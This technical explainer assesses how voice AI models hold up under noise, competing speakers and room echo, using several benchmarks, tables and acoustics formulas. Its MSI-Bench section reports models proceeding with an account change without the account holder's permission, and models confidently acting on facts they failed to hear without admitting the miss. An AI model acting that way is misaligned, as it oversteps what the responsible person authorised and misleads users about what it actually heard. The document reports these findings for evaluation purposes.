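The table shows the percentage of TELEVAL's 300 questions that each of four end-to-end models answered correctly at each ratio. It includes Freeze-Omni, whose language model stays unchanged during speech training, because its score on clean speech almost equals Baichuan-Omni-1.5's.

| Model and noise | Clean | 20 dB | 15 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
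| **Mimo-Audio-Instruct** | 79.3 | | | | | | |
| environmental | | 76.0 | 77.3 | 76.0 | 77.7 | 68.3 | 59.3 |
| white | | 78.3 | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 49.0 |
| babble | | 77.7 | 78.3 | 77.3 | 74.0 | 66.3 | 40.7 |
| **Qwen3-Omni** | 71.0 | | | | | | |
| environmental | | 66.0 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 65.3 | 61.7 | 56.0 |
| white | | 67.7 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 58.7 | 46.3 |
| babble | | 69.0 | 66.3 | 65.0 | 65.3 | 61.3 | 34.7 |
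| **Baichuan-Omni-1.5** | 58.0 | | | | | | |
| environmental | | 59.0 | 58.7 | 56.3 | 57.0 | 54.3 | 49.0 |
| white | | 58.3 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 39.3 |
| babble | | 60.3 | 58.0 | 58.7 | 56.0 | 49.7 | 28.0 |
| **Freeze-Omni** | 57.7 | | | | | | |
| environmental | | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.7 | 50.7 | 42.3 | 27.3 |
| white | | 53.3 | 51.7 | 48.0 | 43.7 | 31.3 | 14.0 |
| babble | | 55.7 | 54.3 | 52.3 | 49.3 | 33.3 | 9.0 |

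For most models, accuracy changes little until the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) drops below about 5 dB, then falls steeply. Averaged over the 11 models in the full results, accuracy in babble falls by 5 points between clean speech and 5 dB, by 8 points between 5 and 0 dB, and by 23 points between 0 and −5 dB. Freeze-Omni's accuracy starts to fall at a higher SNR, especially in white noise.

Where scores fall steeply as noise increases, small differences in the mixing procedure matter a lot. Qwen3-Omni loses nearly 27 points between 0 and −5 dB in babble, or more than 5 points per decibel. The 3 dB discrepancy caused by pauses in a half-silent recording could therefore shift its score by about 16 points, more than most reported gaps between models.

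The steep part also lets us compare models by how much noise they tolerate at the same score. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and Freeze-Omni are level on clean speech, but Freeze-Omni scores 33.3% in babble at 0 dB, and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 would, by interpolation, reach that score at about −4 dB. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 therefore tolerates roughly two and a half times as much noise power.

At −5 dB, ten of the 11 models do best in environmental noise and worst in babble, with white noise in between. The exception, SpeechGPT-2.0-preview, answered one question correctly in babble and none in white noise. At 0 dB, however, ten of the 11 do slightly better in babble than in white noise. The noise spectra may explain this reversal. White noise already masks the high-frequency consonants at 0 dB, but under the assumptions above, it leaves the low band at about 3 dB even when the overall ratio is −5 dB. Babble masks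 the consonants only at a lower overall ratio, and it masks the rest of the speech at about the same ratio.

### Why the curve bends

Part of the bend comes from the decibel scale, because equal steps along the horizontal axis add very unequal amounts of noise. Going from 20 to 15 dB raises the noise from 1% of the speech power to 3%, while going from 0 to −5 dB raises it from 100% to 316%.

Speech is also redundant. Information about each word is spread across many cells of the spectrogram, so when noise masks the weaker cells, a model can still identify the word from the remaining cells and the surrounding words. When noise masks too many cells, the surrounding words are damaged too, and context can no longer make up for the missing information.

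Accuracy falls even more steeply because a question usually depends on several words. TELEVAL's question about the longest river in South America, for example, depends on three key terms. If a model has a 98% chance of recognizing each one, and the chances are independent, it recognizes all three 94% of the time. This drops to 73% if the chance for each term is 90%, and to 22% if it is 60%.

Transcription errors also rise sharply once the noise is loud enough. *The Talking Robot* (2026), a paper on sending messages between robots by sound, tested Whisper on synthetic speech in a mixture of white, pink and brown noise. The character error rate was 0.1% on clean speech, 5.4% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB and 7.6% at 5 dB, then jumped to 35.8% at 0 dB, 64.5% at −5 dB and 89.2% at −10 dB. The sharp rise is therefore not specific to question answering, although the ratio at which it occurs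 varies with the recogniser, the voice and the noise.

Performance holds steady over a wider range of noise levels on tasks that need only the gist. A search engine, for example, can often find the right document even when the query contains a wrong word. *SQuTR* (2026) tests search by spoken query, and its strongest system, built on Qwen3-Embedding-8B, scored 0.776 on clean Chinese speech and 0.730 in the heaviest noise, a loss of 6%.

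### Do other tests agree?

VocalBench supports the finding that recorded noise is milder than white noise. At −5 dB, all 12 models that Liu and colleagues tested scored higher in background noise than in white noise, averaging 2.74 against 2.39 on the five-point scale. GLM-4-Voice, an open model from Zhipu, had the largest gap, 2.84 against 1.87. All the models were tested on the same 100 requests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments would be. If the random draw from MUSAN included many mild sounds, that would have raised every model's score in background noise.

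Six models appear in both VocalBench and TELEVAL, and all six lose more to white noise than to background noise on both benchmarks. The size of the loss is less consistent between the two. When VocalBench scores are measured from the bottom of its scale, GLM-4-Voice keeps 33% of its clean score in white noise and 69% in background noise, close to its 36% and 70% on TELEVAL. But Qwen2.5-Omni keeps 87% in white noise on VocalBench and 67% on TELEVAL. VocalBench's more forgiving advice requests may account for some of that difference.

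*WildSpeech-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) converted requests that people had typed to ChatGPT into speech and added sounds from ESC-50, a collection of short environmental clips. A quarter of the sounds were domestic (door knocks, keyboards, vacuum cleaners), a quarter were urban (sirens, engines, aircraft), and the rest were animals, weather and water, and human sounds such as coughs and footsteps. The four end-to-end models tested, including GPT-4o-Audio, gave significantly worse spoken answers in this noise, and even worse ones when the interference was human speech. Everyday sounds therefore do harm, though less than white noise at the same nominal signal-to-noise ratio. Averaging over all the sounds hides the worst cases, because a siren interferes with speech much more than a mouse click does.

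All of these tests add noise to finished recordings. For *VCB Bench*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead had people re-record Mandarin requests in noisy conditions, using the same speaker as the quiet version wherever possible. These recordings can include the raised voices that mixing leaves out. Qwen3-Omni and MiMo-Audio scored highest under environmental variation, with 85.6 and 85.4 out of 100. The Xiaomi and Qwen3 models also lead TELEVAL in environmental noise. This agreement is some evidence that artificial mixing identifies the right models, but only partial evidence, because the VCB Bench score also covers competing voices, echo and simulated packet loss.

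### Commercial systems

The models in TELEVAL's table are open ones from 2024 and 2025. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* tests a commercial model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in babble at several levels from 15 to 0 dB. Gemini classified the sentiment of spoken sentences correctly 90.4% of the time on clean speech and 80.2% at 0 dB. Guessing between the two answers would score 50%, so Gemini lost a quarter of its margin over chance. A cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B was 2 points behind Gemini on clean speech but lost only 2.6 points, so it was 5.6 points ahead at 0 dB.

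*EVA-Bench* (2026) compares voice agents newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash on whole conversations with and without background noise. With noise, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 0.055 lower on task completion and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 0.033 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, but neither drop was statistically significant. Their turn-taking scores did drop significantly, by 0.102 and 0.057 respectively. Noise can affect a conversation even when the agent recognizes the words correctly, because the agent also has to detect whether a sound is the caller speaking.

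In *EVA-Bench*, the two cascades that used the recogniser Nova-3 lost 0.199 and 0.187 on task completion, while the other four ranged from a loss of 0.072 to a gain of 0.002. The comparison can't separate the effect of Nova-3 from that of the language model, because these two cascades were also the only ones that used models from the GPT-5.4 family.

*EVA-Bench* compares only two conditions, so it doesn't show the noise level at which these models' performance starts to drop sharply. *From Text to Voice* (2026) tests spoken requests for software actions at several signal-to-noise ratios, from 20 down to 5 dB, on systems including GPT-Realtime-1.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Most models' scores on TELEVAL change little over that range. A model with small losses at 5 dB could still fail at 0 dB, so a test meant to find a current model's limit needs to go below 5 dB.

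### Human listeners

Good recognisers can now transcribe noisy speech more accurately than people. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) compared human annotators with Whisper and Parakeet, another large recogniser, on noisy speech and on the same speech after noise suppression. Both recognisers were more accurate than the annotators in every setting. The recognisers and annotators also tended to do worse in the same conditions. Averaged by condition, the accuracy of several Whisper versions correlated with human accuracy at 0.97 or higher.

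In the steep part of TELEVAL's curve, Qwen3-Omni gives about half as many correct answers in babble at −5 dB as on clean speech. If people do no better than a recogniser in noise that heavy, some of the questions it no longer answers correctly may be impossible for any listener to understand.

Humans are at a disadvantage under some kinds of interference, but they can do far better than a current model when the masking sound is another person's intelligible speech. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), people recovered 98.5% of the target information at the easiest level, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 62.5%.

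## Background speakers

A *background speaker* is anyone, other than the user, whose words are intelligible in the recording. Their speech can hide the user's words, as noise can, and a model may also mistake it for part of the request. Researchers who study human hearing call the first effect *energetic masking* and the second *informational masking*.

Suppose the courier's customer says "send a package to fifteen Oak Street" while a colleague at the next desk says into a phone, "no, cancel the Elm Street one". The assistant can go wrong in three ways:

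- It doesn't hear the user. The colleague's voice covers "fifteen", and the house number is lost, just as it would be under traffic noise.
- It mixes the two people's words and sends the package to fifteen Elm Street.
- It obeys the wrong person and cancels a delivery that the customer never mentioned.

Better speech recognition mainly helps recover missed words, such as a house number. To avoid mixing up what different people said, the system has to keep track of which voice said which words. A cascade is especially prone to this mixing because an ordinary transcript runs all the words together with no speaker labels. Even with a perfect, speaker-labelled transcript, an assistant could still follow a colleague's instructions if it can't identify which of the two speakers is its user.

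### One voice, several voices and babble

TELEVAL has separate sets for one background speaker and for several, so both can be compared with babble, where no single voice is intelligible. Li and colleagues took the background voices from WenetSpeech4TTS, a collection of Mandarin speech for training speech synthesisers, and simulated how they would sound in a room. The table shows the percentage of questions that five models answered correctly, and the average for all 11 models in the full results.

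| Model | Clean | Babble, 0 dB | One speaker, 0 dB | Several, 0 dB | Babble, −5 dB | One speaker, −5 dB | Several, −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimo-Audio-Instruct | 79.3 | 66.3 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 40.7 | 38.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 71.0 | 61.3 | 48.3 | 45.0 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | 65.3 | 55.7 | 48.3 | 48.0 | 24.3 | 30.3 | 16.7 |
| StepAudio2-mini | 59.7 | 54.0 | 43.7 | 39.3 | 30.0 | 19.7 | 11.0 |
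| Freeze-Omni | 57.7 | 33.3 | 30.7 | 25.7 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 6.3 |
| Average of 11 | 58.5 | 44.7 | 39.1 | 36.2 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 12.7 |

When the background is quiet, at 20 dB, the 11 models average 57.3% in all three sets, whatever the background contains. At 0 dB, 10 of the 11 do worse with one background speaker than with babble. Qwen3-Omni has the largest gap, at 13 points.

Energetic masking alone would predict the opposite. One person pauses between phrases, so a single voice should leave more gaps than babble of the same average power and mask less of the request. The lower scores with a single voice suggest that its intelligible words also cause errors.

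The evidence is confounded, though. The simulated room adds echo to the background voices, and a voice that pauses is louder than its nominal level while it is speaking. TELEVAL doesn't include background speech played backwards, which would be a better control because it keeps the voice's power and most of its rhythm but removes the words.

At −5 dB, the comparison between babble and one speaker is less consistent. Four of the 11 models, including Kimi-Audio and Freeze-Omni, do better with one speaker than with babble, perhaps because babble this loud masks almost all of the target speech. Ten of the 11 do worst with several speakers, probably because several voices fill most of the gaps a single speaker would leave and may still be intelligible.

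WildSpeech-Bench also found that human speech in the background did more damage than everyday sounds. To add speech, Zhang and colleagues mixed three random clips from LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook readings, into each request. But audiobook readers talk almost continuously, while a door knock or a car horn is brief, so the difference could come largely from how much of each request the sound covered.

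### When the other voice is louder

At −5 dB, a single background speaker is louder than the user. Even a model that recognizes both people's speech perfectly has to determine which of them to answer, and loudness, the usual cue, now indicates the wrong person.

Other cues may still help a model tell the user from a background speaker. A distant voice carries more echo than a close one, so the simulated room may make TELEVAL's background speakers sound further away. The wording also helps, because the user asks a factual question and the other person is probably talking about something else. In a longer conversation, the model could also match the voice to earlier turns, and a device with several microphones could use the direction each voice comes from. TELEVAL's robustness questions are single requests, so a model has to rely mostly on echo and wording.

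If two strangers speak at once, equally loud and equally close, the recording doesn't determine which of them is the user. Suppose one asks for the longest river in South America and the other for the capital of France. The tester decides which speaker is the user by choosing one question as the "clean" file. If that is the river question, a model that answers "Paris" is wrong even though it heard the speech correctly, and no training could make it choose the right speaker more than half the time.

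Such an item doesn't measure robustness, because the model can recover the words of the request but not the identity of the person making it. TELEVAL's items are better, since most listeners would probably recognize the question as the part meant for an assistant. Even so, its single-speaker score at −5 dB combines two abilities, separating the voices and deciding which one matters. The scoring doesn't distinguish between them, because it marks a reply to the background speaker, a reply that blends both people's words and a reply to neither as equally wrong. It also marks a reply as right if it happens to answer both people.

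Testers could fix most of this by starting each recording with a few seconds of the user speaking alone and sorting the wrong answers by type. Without that, the results at 5 dB and above measure robustness more reliably, because the user is clearly the louder of the two speakers. The losses at these levels are also much smaller. With one background speaker at 5 dB, the 11 models average 49.9%, compared with 53.1% in babble.

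### Televisions, radios and songs

Many of the competing voices in a home come from loudspeakers. VCB Bench includes 292 Mandarin requests that people recorded amid what Hu and colleagues call "vocal noise": television, background conversations, songs with lyrics, and radio broadcasts.

These requests make up 56% of the benchmark's environmental set, on which Qwen3-Omni scored 85.6 out of 100. If that average weights every item equally, as the benchmark's general-knowledge scores do, Qwen3-Omni must have averaged at least 74 on vocal noise, even with full marks on everything else. In TELEVAL, by contrast, its performance collapses at −5 dB. The difference may be partly because people usually sit closer to their phone than to their television, and raise their voice in noisy surroundings. The scoring is also more lenient, since a judge model marks most replies from 1 to 5.

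Competing voices weren't the worst condition either. For most models, Hu and colleagues found the steepest drops with echo, fast speech and elderly speakers.

Kimi-Audio's ranking depends on the test. It has the second-highest TELEVAL score with one background speaker at −5 dB, but the lowest environmental score of the nine models in VCB Bench, 65.1. Hu and colleagues score a transcript of each spoken reply, so unclear speech can lower a model's score, and they found Kimi-Audio's speech unclear. It also came last when the speaker or the wording varied, so its low environmental score is weak evidence of how well it handles other voices.

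### Third-party interruptions

Background speakers often cut in rather than talk at the same time as the user. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks, "Should we order the new pasta?", and a companion who adds, "No, let's just get the usual." An assistant that mistakes the two speakers for one person changing their mind will answer the wrong question.

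To build their test, Lee and colleagues took recorded requests to voice assistants and had a language model write an interruption for each, following one of 26 scenarios such as a correction, a helpful clarification or a quarrel. They then synthesised the two parts in different voices and kept only recordings that Whisper transcribed without error. Because this almost removes the difficulty of hearing the user, the test mainly measures whether a model detects that a second person has spoken and responds sensibly.

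An assistant should sometimes take a second speaker into account, such as when the customer says "fifteen Oak Street" and a colleague calls out "it's fifty, they moved". Lee and colleagues therefore divide interruptions into *actionable* ones, which contribute to what the user wants, and *ignorable* ones, which don't. A judge model decides whether each reply handles the interruption correctly.

The main set, TPI-Test, has 2,000 interruptions. A companion set, Janus-Test, has 2,000 recordings in which one voice speaks both parts. The researchers chose exchanges whose words could plausibly come from one person, so only the sound shows whether there was an interruption. A good model should follow the interruption policy often on TPI-Test and rarely on Janus-Test.

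| Model | Follows the policy with two speakers (%) | Wrongly treats one speaker as two (%) | Helpfulness with two speakers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 21 | 9 | 4.06 |
| Kimi-Audio | 22 | 13 | 3.29 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 19 | 1 | 3.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 24 | 12 | 3.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, trained on interruptions | 82 | 86 | 4.32 |
| The same, plus ordinary requests | 82 | 67 | 4.29 |
| The same, plus one-voice counterexamples | 83 | 16 | 4.16 |

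The untrained models mostly treat the two people as one. Kimi-Audio's replies to matching recordings from the two sets were almost identical despite the change of voice (0.99 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap). An end-to-end model has access to the sound of each voice but doesn't necessarily use it.

However, the policy scores probably exaggerate the problem. Lee and colleagues devised the policy, and the untrained models had never seen it, so a reasonable reply in another style could count as a failure. GPT-4o-Audio follows the policy a quarter as often as the final trained model, but its helpfulness score is only 0.1 lower.

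After training on interruptions alone, Qwen2.5-Omni handled 82% of them correctly, but it also found an interruption in 86% of the recordings with a single speaker. It relied mostly on what interruptions are usually about and little on who was speaking. Adding ordinary single-speaker requests to the training data helped only a little. Adding examples with the same words as an interruption but only one voice reduced false alarms to 16%, close to the 12% before any training, because the sound was then the only way to tell the two apart.

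Some of the improvement carries over to real voices. On 100 recordings from meetings, the sitcom *Friends* and the researchers' own sessions, the share of correctly handled interruptions rose from 17% to 60%.

Instructions were a poor substitute for training. Lee and colleagues told Qwen2.5-Omni, which had not been trained for this task, that several people were in the room and whether to use or ignore the second speaker. It followed this policy 37% of the time, up from 24%, but mostly by ignoring the second speaker in every case. Its helpfulness also fell slightly.

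### When the background speech is wanted

Background speech is usually something the assistant should ignore, but in one of the six kinds of test in *MSI-Bench*, from the speech company Boson AI, the assistant needs a fact that someone mentions only in the background. In one example, a distant neighbour at a cookout says that outdoor music must now stop by nine, and a guest replies, "Nine, not ten?" Meanwhile, the host is telling people that the chicken wings need ten more minutes. The host then asks the assistant to switch off the patio speaker "at whatever time they just said over the fence".

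Gemini 3.5 Flash set the speaker to switch off at nine, while Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, set it to switch off at ten. The benchmark's caption attributes this error to the ten minutes mentioned for the wings, but the guest over the fence also said "ten", so the model may have used the right conversation and picked the wrong number from it.

To see how loudness affects this task, the researchers remixed the same voice recordings at seven levels for each of the 96 English cases of this type. The background speech has about six times the power of the foreground conversation at the easiest level, +8 dB, and about a sixth at the hardest, −8 dB. Three paid listeners did the same task.

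The gap between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on this task, closes as the background speech gets quieter. The listeners' average falls from 98.5% at +8 dB to 15.5% at −8 dB, and Gemini's score falls from 62.5% to 15.6%. At +8 dB, nearly all of Gemini's misses were avoidable, because people caught the fact almost every time. At −8 dB, people did no better than Gemini, so its low score there is due more to the recordings than to the model. There were only three listeners, but the 36-point gap at +8 dB is too large to be explained by the small panel.

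These percentages measure how well a system finds and uses background speech, whereas TELEVAL's measure how well a system ignores it. The two abilities can conflict, because a system that removes every voice but the user's would do well on TELEVAL's questions and fail on the cookout example.

The models also differ in how often they indicate that they missed something. GPT Realtime 2.1 did so for between 42% and 56% of its misses at every level. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 44.4% at +8 dB to 6.2% at −8 dB. GPT Audio 1.5's rate fell from 23.3% to 10.5% over the same range, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

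At +8 dB, Gemini missed the fact in 36 of the 96 cases and acknowledged the miss in 16 of them, leaving 20 replies or actions with no basis in what was said. At −8 dB, misses rose to 81 and acknowledgements fell to five, leaving 76 such replies or actions. Across the three models, the share of replies that used a fact from the louder foreground conversation instead rose from 6.9% to 18.4%. Users would find these errors hard to spot because the assistant repeats something that somebody did say.

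### Whose words count

The rest of *MSI-Bench* helps separate errors in hearing from errors in judgment. In one scene, a teenager asks a shop's assistant to upgrade his mobile plan. His mother, who holds the account, has said only that they'll deal with it another day, so the assistant should wait for her. In another kind of scene, one person asks the assistant to keep a secret from another. The researchers tested nine model configurations on both kinds, first with the audio and then with a transcript that labelled each speaker.

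A model that fails with the audio but not with the transcript has trouble hearing who said what. This was largely the case for Gemma 4 12B and MiMo-Audio, which gained between 21 and 44 points from the transcript, averaged over the two kinds of scene. The two Gemini models gained at most 10.4 points and still failed 10% to 22% of cases with every line correctly labelled. Most of their remaining errors are errors of judgement, which cleaner sound wouldn't fix. When the person in charge hadn't decided, open models as a group went ahead without permission about as often with the transcript (33.3% of cases) as with the audio (28.6%).

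Another test cut the conversation off while people were still talking to each other, so the correct response was silence. Gemini 3.1 Pro replied in 21.5% of these English cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 48.2% and Qwen3-Omni in 92.2%. Some of these replies probably occurred because most of these models normally receive a recording only when a reply is due, rather than because they confused who was speaking. They would still be errors in a phone agent or smart speaker that listens all the time.

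It isn't clear how much the number of speakers matters. In *MSI-Bench*, four of the strongest models did as well with three speakers as with two. In *Listen, Pause, and Reason* (2026), a study of reasoning about audio, the base model scored 80.26% with two speakers and dropped sharply with more. The second study includes tests with seven or more speakers, so both results could hold. Adding a third speaker may make little difference, while a crowded meeting gives a model many more chances to attribute a remark to the wrong person.

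## Reverberation and distance from the microphone

When the customer says "fifteen" in a tiled kitchen, the microphone picks up the word straight from the mouth and then, slightly later, its echoes from the walls, floor and ceiling. *Reverberation* is the sum of these overlapping echoes. Speaking up doesn't help as it would with noise, because the echoes come from the customer's own voice and get louder by the same amount.

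### The room impulse response

A *room impulse response* is what the microphone would record if someone made a single very short click where the speaker stands. It begins with a spike for the direct sound, followed by a few separate spikes for the *early reflections*, sound that has bounced only once or twice. After that, the echoes arrive so densely that they merge into a decaying *late tail*. For speech, acousticians usually put the boundary between early and late at about 50 milliseconds after the direct sound arrives. An echo with that delay has travelled about 17 metres further than the direct sound.

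Each sample of a recording acts like a small click that sets off its own copy of the response, scaled by the sample's value. Adding up all these copies gives the reverberant recording, an operation known as *convolution*:

$$y[n] = \sum_{k} h[k]\, s[n-k]$$

Here $s$ is the clean speech, $h$ is the impulse response and $k$ is the delay in samples. In a toy room with a single echo that arrives two samples late at half the amplitude, $h = (1, 0, 0.5)$. If the speech consists of the samples 4 and 2 followed by silence, the microphone records 4, 2, 2, 1. The last two values are echo, recorded after the speech has stopped.

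The late tail damages speech in the same way. To say the *k* sound in "package", the speaker stops the air for perhaps 80 milliseconds, and that silence helps identify the consonant. The tail of the preceding vowel fills the silence. In a room where sound takes 0.4 seconds to fall by 60 dB, the tail drops by 12 dB during the gap, which leaves a clear dip. If that fall takes 3 seconds, the tail drops by only 1.6 dB, and the gap almost disappears.

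Early reflections do less harm and can even help. An encoder's windows typically last 25 milliseconds, so an echo that arrives 5 milliseconds late falls mostly in the same window as the direct sound and adds energy to the same cells of the spectrogram. People benefit too, because the ear merges quick echoes with the original into one slightly louder voice. (The echo also strengthens some frequencies and cancels others, so the benefit isn't entirely free.)

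### Reverberation time and distance

The usual measure of a room's reverberation is its *RT60*, the time sound takes to fall by 60 dB, or to a millionth of its power, after the source stops. A furnished living room typically has an RT60 of around half a second, and a large stone church several seconds. Sabine's formula estimates it from the room's size and surfaces:

$$\text{RT60} = \frac{0.161\,V}{S\,a}$$

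$V$ is the volume in cubic metres, $S$ is the total area of the walls, floor and ceiling in square metres, and $a$ is the average share of sound energy that these surfaces absorb at each bounce. A living room of 5 by 4 by 2.5 metres has a volume of 50 cubic metres and a surface area of 85 square metres. If its surfaces absorb a fifth of the energy at each bounce, its RT60 is 0.47 seconds.

RT60 is a property of the room and is nearly the same wherever the customer stands. Distance changes something else, the *direct-to-reverberant ratio*. The direct sound weakens by 6 dB each time the distance doubles, while the reflected sound comes from all sides and stays roughly constant across the room. The two are equally strong at the *critical distance*, which for a source that radiates evenly in all directions is about

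$$r_c \approx 0.057\sqrt{\frac{V}{\text{RT60}}}$$

metres. In the living room above, this is just under 0.6 metres. A phone held at the mouth therefore picks up mostly direct sound, while a smart speaker 3 metres away receives reflected sound about 14 dB stronger than the direct sound. Both recordings come from a room with the same RT60, so that number alone says little about how hard a recording is to understand.

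### The image source method

Li and colleagues simulated TELEVAL's rooms with pyroomacoustics, a Python library, using its *image source method*. The method treats every wall as a mirror. A sound that bounces off a wall travels exactly as far as one that comes in a straight line from the speaker's mirror image behind the wall, so a program can replace the reflections with imaginary extra speakers. The steps are:

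1. Choose a room, the absorption of its surfaces, and the two positions. TELEVAL's rooms are 6–20 metres long, 4–16 wide and 3–6 high. The microphone is within 10 centimetres of the centre of the floor plan, at a height of 1–1.5 metres. For the reverberation recordings, the speaker is at least a metre from the walls, at a height of 1.4–2.1 metres.
2. Mirror the speaker in each of the six surfaces. These six images stand for the echoes that bounce once.
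3. Mirror the images again to get the 18 echoes that bounce twice, and continue up to a chosen number of bounces.
4. Compute each image's distance from the microphone. Dividing it by the speed of sound gives the delay. The amplitude is inversely proportional to the distance and also shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-a}$ at each bounce.
5. Put a spike at each delay to form the impulse response, then convolve the clean recording with it.

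Suppose the microphone is in the middle of the smallest room, 6 by 4 by 3 metres, and the speaker is 1.5 metres away towards an end wall, at the same height. The speaker's image in that wall is 4.5 metres from the microphone, so the echo travels 3 metres further than the direct sound and arrives 8.7 milliseconds later, or 140 samples at 16,000 Hz. If the wall absorbs 30% of the energy, the echo has 28% of the direct sound's amplitude, or 11 dB less.

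Simulating long reverberation times takes a very large number of images. In 3 seconds, sound travels about 1,030 metres, and in a medium-sized TELEVAL room (13 by 10 by 4.5 metres), nearly 8 million images lie within that range. Stopping after fewer bounces saves computing time, but it cuts the reverberant tail short and makes the room less reverberant than its label. TELEVAL's description gives neither the maximum number of bounces nor an RT60 measured from the finished responses, so its reverberation times are best read as targets rather than measured values.

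### The 100-millisecond setting

The shortest of these targets is hard to reach at all. The smallest room has a volume of 72 cubic metres and a surface area of 108 square metres. Even if its walls absorbed all the sound that hit them, Sabine's formula would give

$$\frac{0.161 \times 72}{108 \times 1} \approx 0.107 \text{ seconds.}$$

Every other room in TELEVAL's range has a longer minimum RT60, up to 0.29 seconds for the largest. An RT60 of 0.1 seconds would therefore require walls that absorb more than 100% of the energy. The pyroomacoustics function that calculates absorption from a target RT60 stops with an error in this case.

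Sabine's formula is unreliable when absorption is this high. A room with fully absorbing walls has no echoes, so its true reverberation time is zero, not 0.107 seconds. The formula assumes that sound bounces many times and fills the room evenly, which is roughly true only when absorption is low. Eyring's later version replaces $a$ with $-\ln(1-a)$ and does allow a reverberation time of 100 milliseconds, with an absorption of 66% in the smallest room and 94% in the largest.

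Li and colleagues don't explain how they chose the absorption for this setting, but the echoes would be very weak whether they used Eyring's formula or capped absorption at 100%. The setting is therefore closer to a second clean baseline than to a slightly echoing room. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 scored higher here than on clean speech, which early reflections are unlikely to explain, although a side effect of the processing, such as a change in volume, might.

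### Up to 3 seconds and 5 metres

Reverberation alone lowers accuracy only slightly on TELEVAL. The table shows the percentage of questions that five of the models answered correctly, and the average for all 11 models in the full results.

| Model | Clean | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 1 m away | 5 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimo-Audio-Instruct | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 77.7 | 75.7 | 77.7 | 76.7 |
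| Qwen3-Omni | 71.0 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 67.3 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 70.3 | 69.0 |
| Freeze-Omni | 57.7 | 55.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 59.0 | 54.7 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 53.0 | 51.7 | 52.3 | 54.0 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 51.7 | 49.3 |
| SpeechGPT-2.0-preview | 36.3 | 33.7 | 38.0 | 34.3 | 33.0 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 28.7 |
| Average of 11 | 58.5 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 58.1 | 57.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 | 56.4 |

At an RT60 of 3 seconds, Qwen3-Omni loses 3.7 points, or 11 questions out of 300. The average model loses 2.2 points, less than half of what it loses in babble at 5 dB. Few users will talk to an assistant in a room this reverberant. In the medium-sized room, it requires surfaces that absorb only 7% of the sound, which suggests bare hard walls and hardly any furniture. At half a second, which is more typical of a home, the average score is almost the same as on clean speech.

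Moving the speaker from 1 to 5 metres away lowers scores by 1.6 points on average, and SpeechGPT-2.0-preview alone accounts for a third of that drop. Room size also affects the comparison. The corners of the smallest room are only 3.6 metres from its centre, measured along the floor, so the 5-metre recordings must come from larger rooms. A larger room with the same RT60 has a greater critical distance, which offsets part of the effect of moving the speaker away.

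More importantly, TELEVAL's distance recordings contain no added noise, so its results apply to quiet rooms. Between 1 and 5 metres, the customer's direct voice weakens by 14 dB, but the hum of an extractor fan near the microphone stays the same. If the voice is 15 dB above the fan at 1 metre, it is only 1 dB above it at 5 metres, close to where most models' accuracy starts to fall steeply. VocalBench's low-pass "far-field" condition doesn't test this combination of distance and noise either.

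### Why other tests find more damage

VocalBench also has a 3-second reverberation setting, but its results look very different. Liu and colleagues found that GLM-4-Voice kept only 45.6% of its clean score and Freeze-Omni 50.7%. The next table compares the six models that both benchmarks tested, in reverberation and in white noise. Each figure is the percentage of its clean score that the model kept. VocalBench's scale starts at 1, so we subtracted 1 from its scores before calculating the percentages.

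| Model | White noise at −5 dB, TELEVAL | White noise at −5 dB, VocalBench | 3 s reverberation, TELEVAL | 3 s reverberation, VocalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 33 | 95 | 25 |
| Freeze-Omni | 24 | 48 | 96 | 25 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 68 | 65 | 101 | 49 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 41 | 80 | 95 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 67 | 87 | 101 | 79 |
| Kimi-Audio | 62 | 75 | 98 | 94 |

Language is one possible cause, since TELEVAL's robustness questions are in Chinese and VocalBench's requests are in English. GLM-4-Voice isn't generally weak in English, since with clean speech it correctly answers 67.7% of the English version of TELEVAL's questions and 53.0% of the Chinese version. It may still cope worse with distorted English. Over six distortions, it keeps an average of 80.9% of its clean score in *VocalBench-zh*, the Mandarin counterpart of VocalBench, compared with 57.1% in the English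 test. But Freeze-Omni's averages are similar in both languages, at 69.1% and 65.3%, so language is unlikely to explain its collapse.

The benchmarks also differ in task, since TELEVAL uses factual questions and VocalBench uses requests for advice. But language and task are probably not the main causes, because they should also make VocalBench much harsher in white noise. VocalBench is harsher than TELEVAL for all six models in reverberation, but in white noise it is clearly milder for four of them and about the same for the other two.

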